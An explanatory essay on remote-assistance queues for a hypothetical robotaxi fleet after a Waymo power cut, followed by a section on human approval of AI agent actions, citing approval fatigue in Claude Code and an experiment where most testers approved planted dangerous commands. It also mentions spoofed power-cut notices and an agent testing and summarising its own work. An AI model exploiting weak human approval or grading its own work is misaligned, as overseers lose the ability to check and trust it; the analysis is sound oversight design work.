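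Waymo gives no figures for requests or staff, so suppose it happens to Larkline. Each of the fourteen assistants takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 28 a minute. On an ordinary day each of the 600 cars asks once an hour, which makes ten requests a minute. During a power cut each car asks every 17 minutes, which makes about 35. The queue then grows steadily:

waiting requests = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes since the power cut

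delay for a new request = waiting requests / answers per minute

| Time since the power cut | Waiting requests | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 210 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 420 | 15 minutes |

The delay grows by 15 seconds every minute for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate. The assistants would have to answer each request in 24 seconds to stop the queue growing, and hurrying could lead to mistakes.

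In a real fleet, the queue cannot grow forever because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send new requests. With these numbers, the queue would level off at about 120 cars, each stopped for more than four minutes. If each moving car asked for help every five minutes, the queue would level off at about 460 cars, each stopped for about 16 minutes. The stopped cars would also block traffic, which could make other cars ask for help.

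Doubling the staff would raise the limit to 56 answers a minute, still far below the 120 requests a minute that 600 cars would send if each asked every five minutes. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests, and began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. During the outage it also paused the service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

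A power-cut notice lets one decision cover thousands of junctions, but an attacker could fake a notice and make every car less cautious at once. Larkline's cars should therefore rely on a notice only at junctions where their own cameras also show that the traffic lights are out.

After the power cut, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, said that regulators should require proof that a company could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Larkline could start with a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars request help at the same time. One of the requests should come from a staged attack, since a real attacker could cause a flood of harmless requests to hide a dangerous one.

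### Approving what an AI agent does

Even an assistant with plenty of time may approve a request without properly checking it. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that human oversight of AI systems is often only a formality. Because nobody fully understands these systems, Dykstra wants organisations to record their assumptions, their evidence, what they still do not know and who is responsible. To intervene meaningfully, a person needs the authority to refuse, enough time, evidence to judge by and a suitable interface. Without these, the person becomes a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a decision they could not really influence.

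The evidence also has to be independent of the AI. If an agent repairs some code, writes the tests and summarises the results, a reviewer who reads only the summary is relying on the agent's own account of its work. Dykstra suggests checking the repair with tests that the agent did not write and cannot change.

Dykstra does not test the framework, but data on coding agents allow a partial test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

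Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so the 97% does not prove that people are careless. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

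The testers had the authority to refuse and the evidence on the screen, yet most approved the command. Either Dykstra's list leaves out attention, or an interface that shows dozens of similar requests in a row is unsuitable. Dykstra would probably choose the second, because the paper lists approval fatigue among the weaknesses that attackers can exploit. The fall from 17% to 5% also supports it. But if every interface that people fail with counts as unsuitable, no experiment could prove the argument wrong. Designers need to define a suitable interface in advance, for example by setting a maximum number of requests per hour, and then test that definition.

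Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests they think harder about plans, although they may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous.

There are reasons to be cautious about the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check would block a harmless one.

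Even so, the results suggest that asking a person to approve every command adds very little to an automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people refused only six of those it let through. Together they would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People should probably see only the few commands that the check cannot classify confidently or that could do the most damage. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

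Larkline's second approvers could fall into the same habit if they had to confirm sixty routine orders a day. The company should require their approval only for rare orders that affect many cars. Before such an order takes effect, Larkline could make the approver type in the number of cars and the district shown on a separate screen, instead of clicking "approve". It would then need to test this by staging some false orders.
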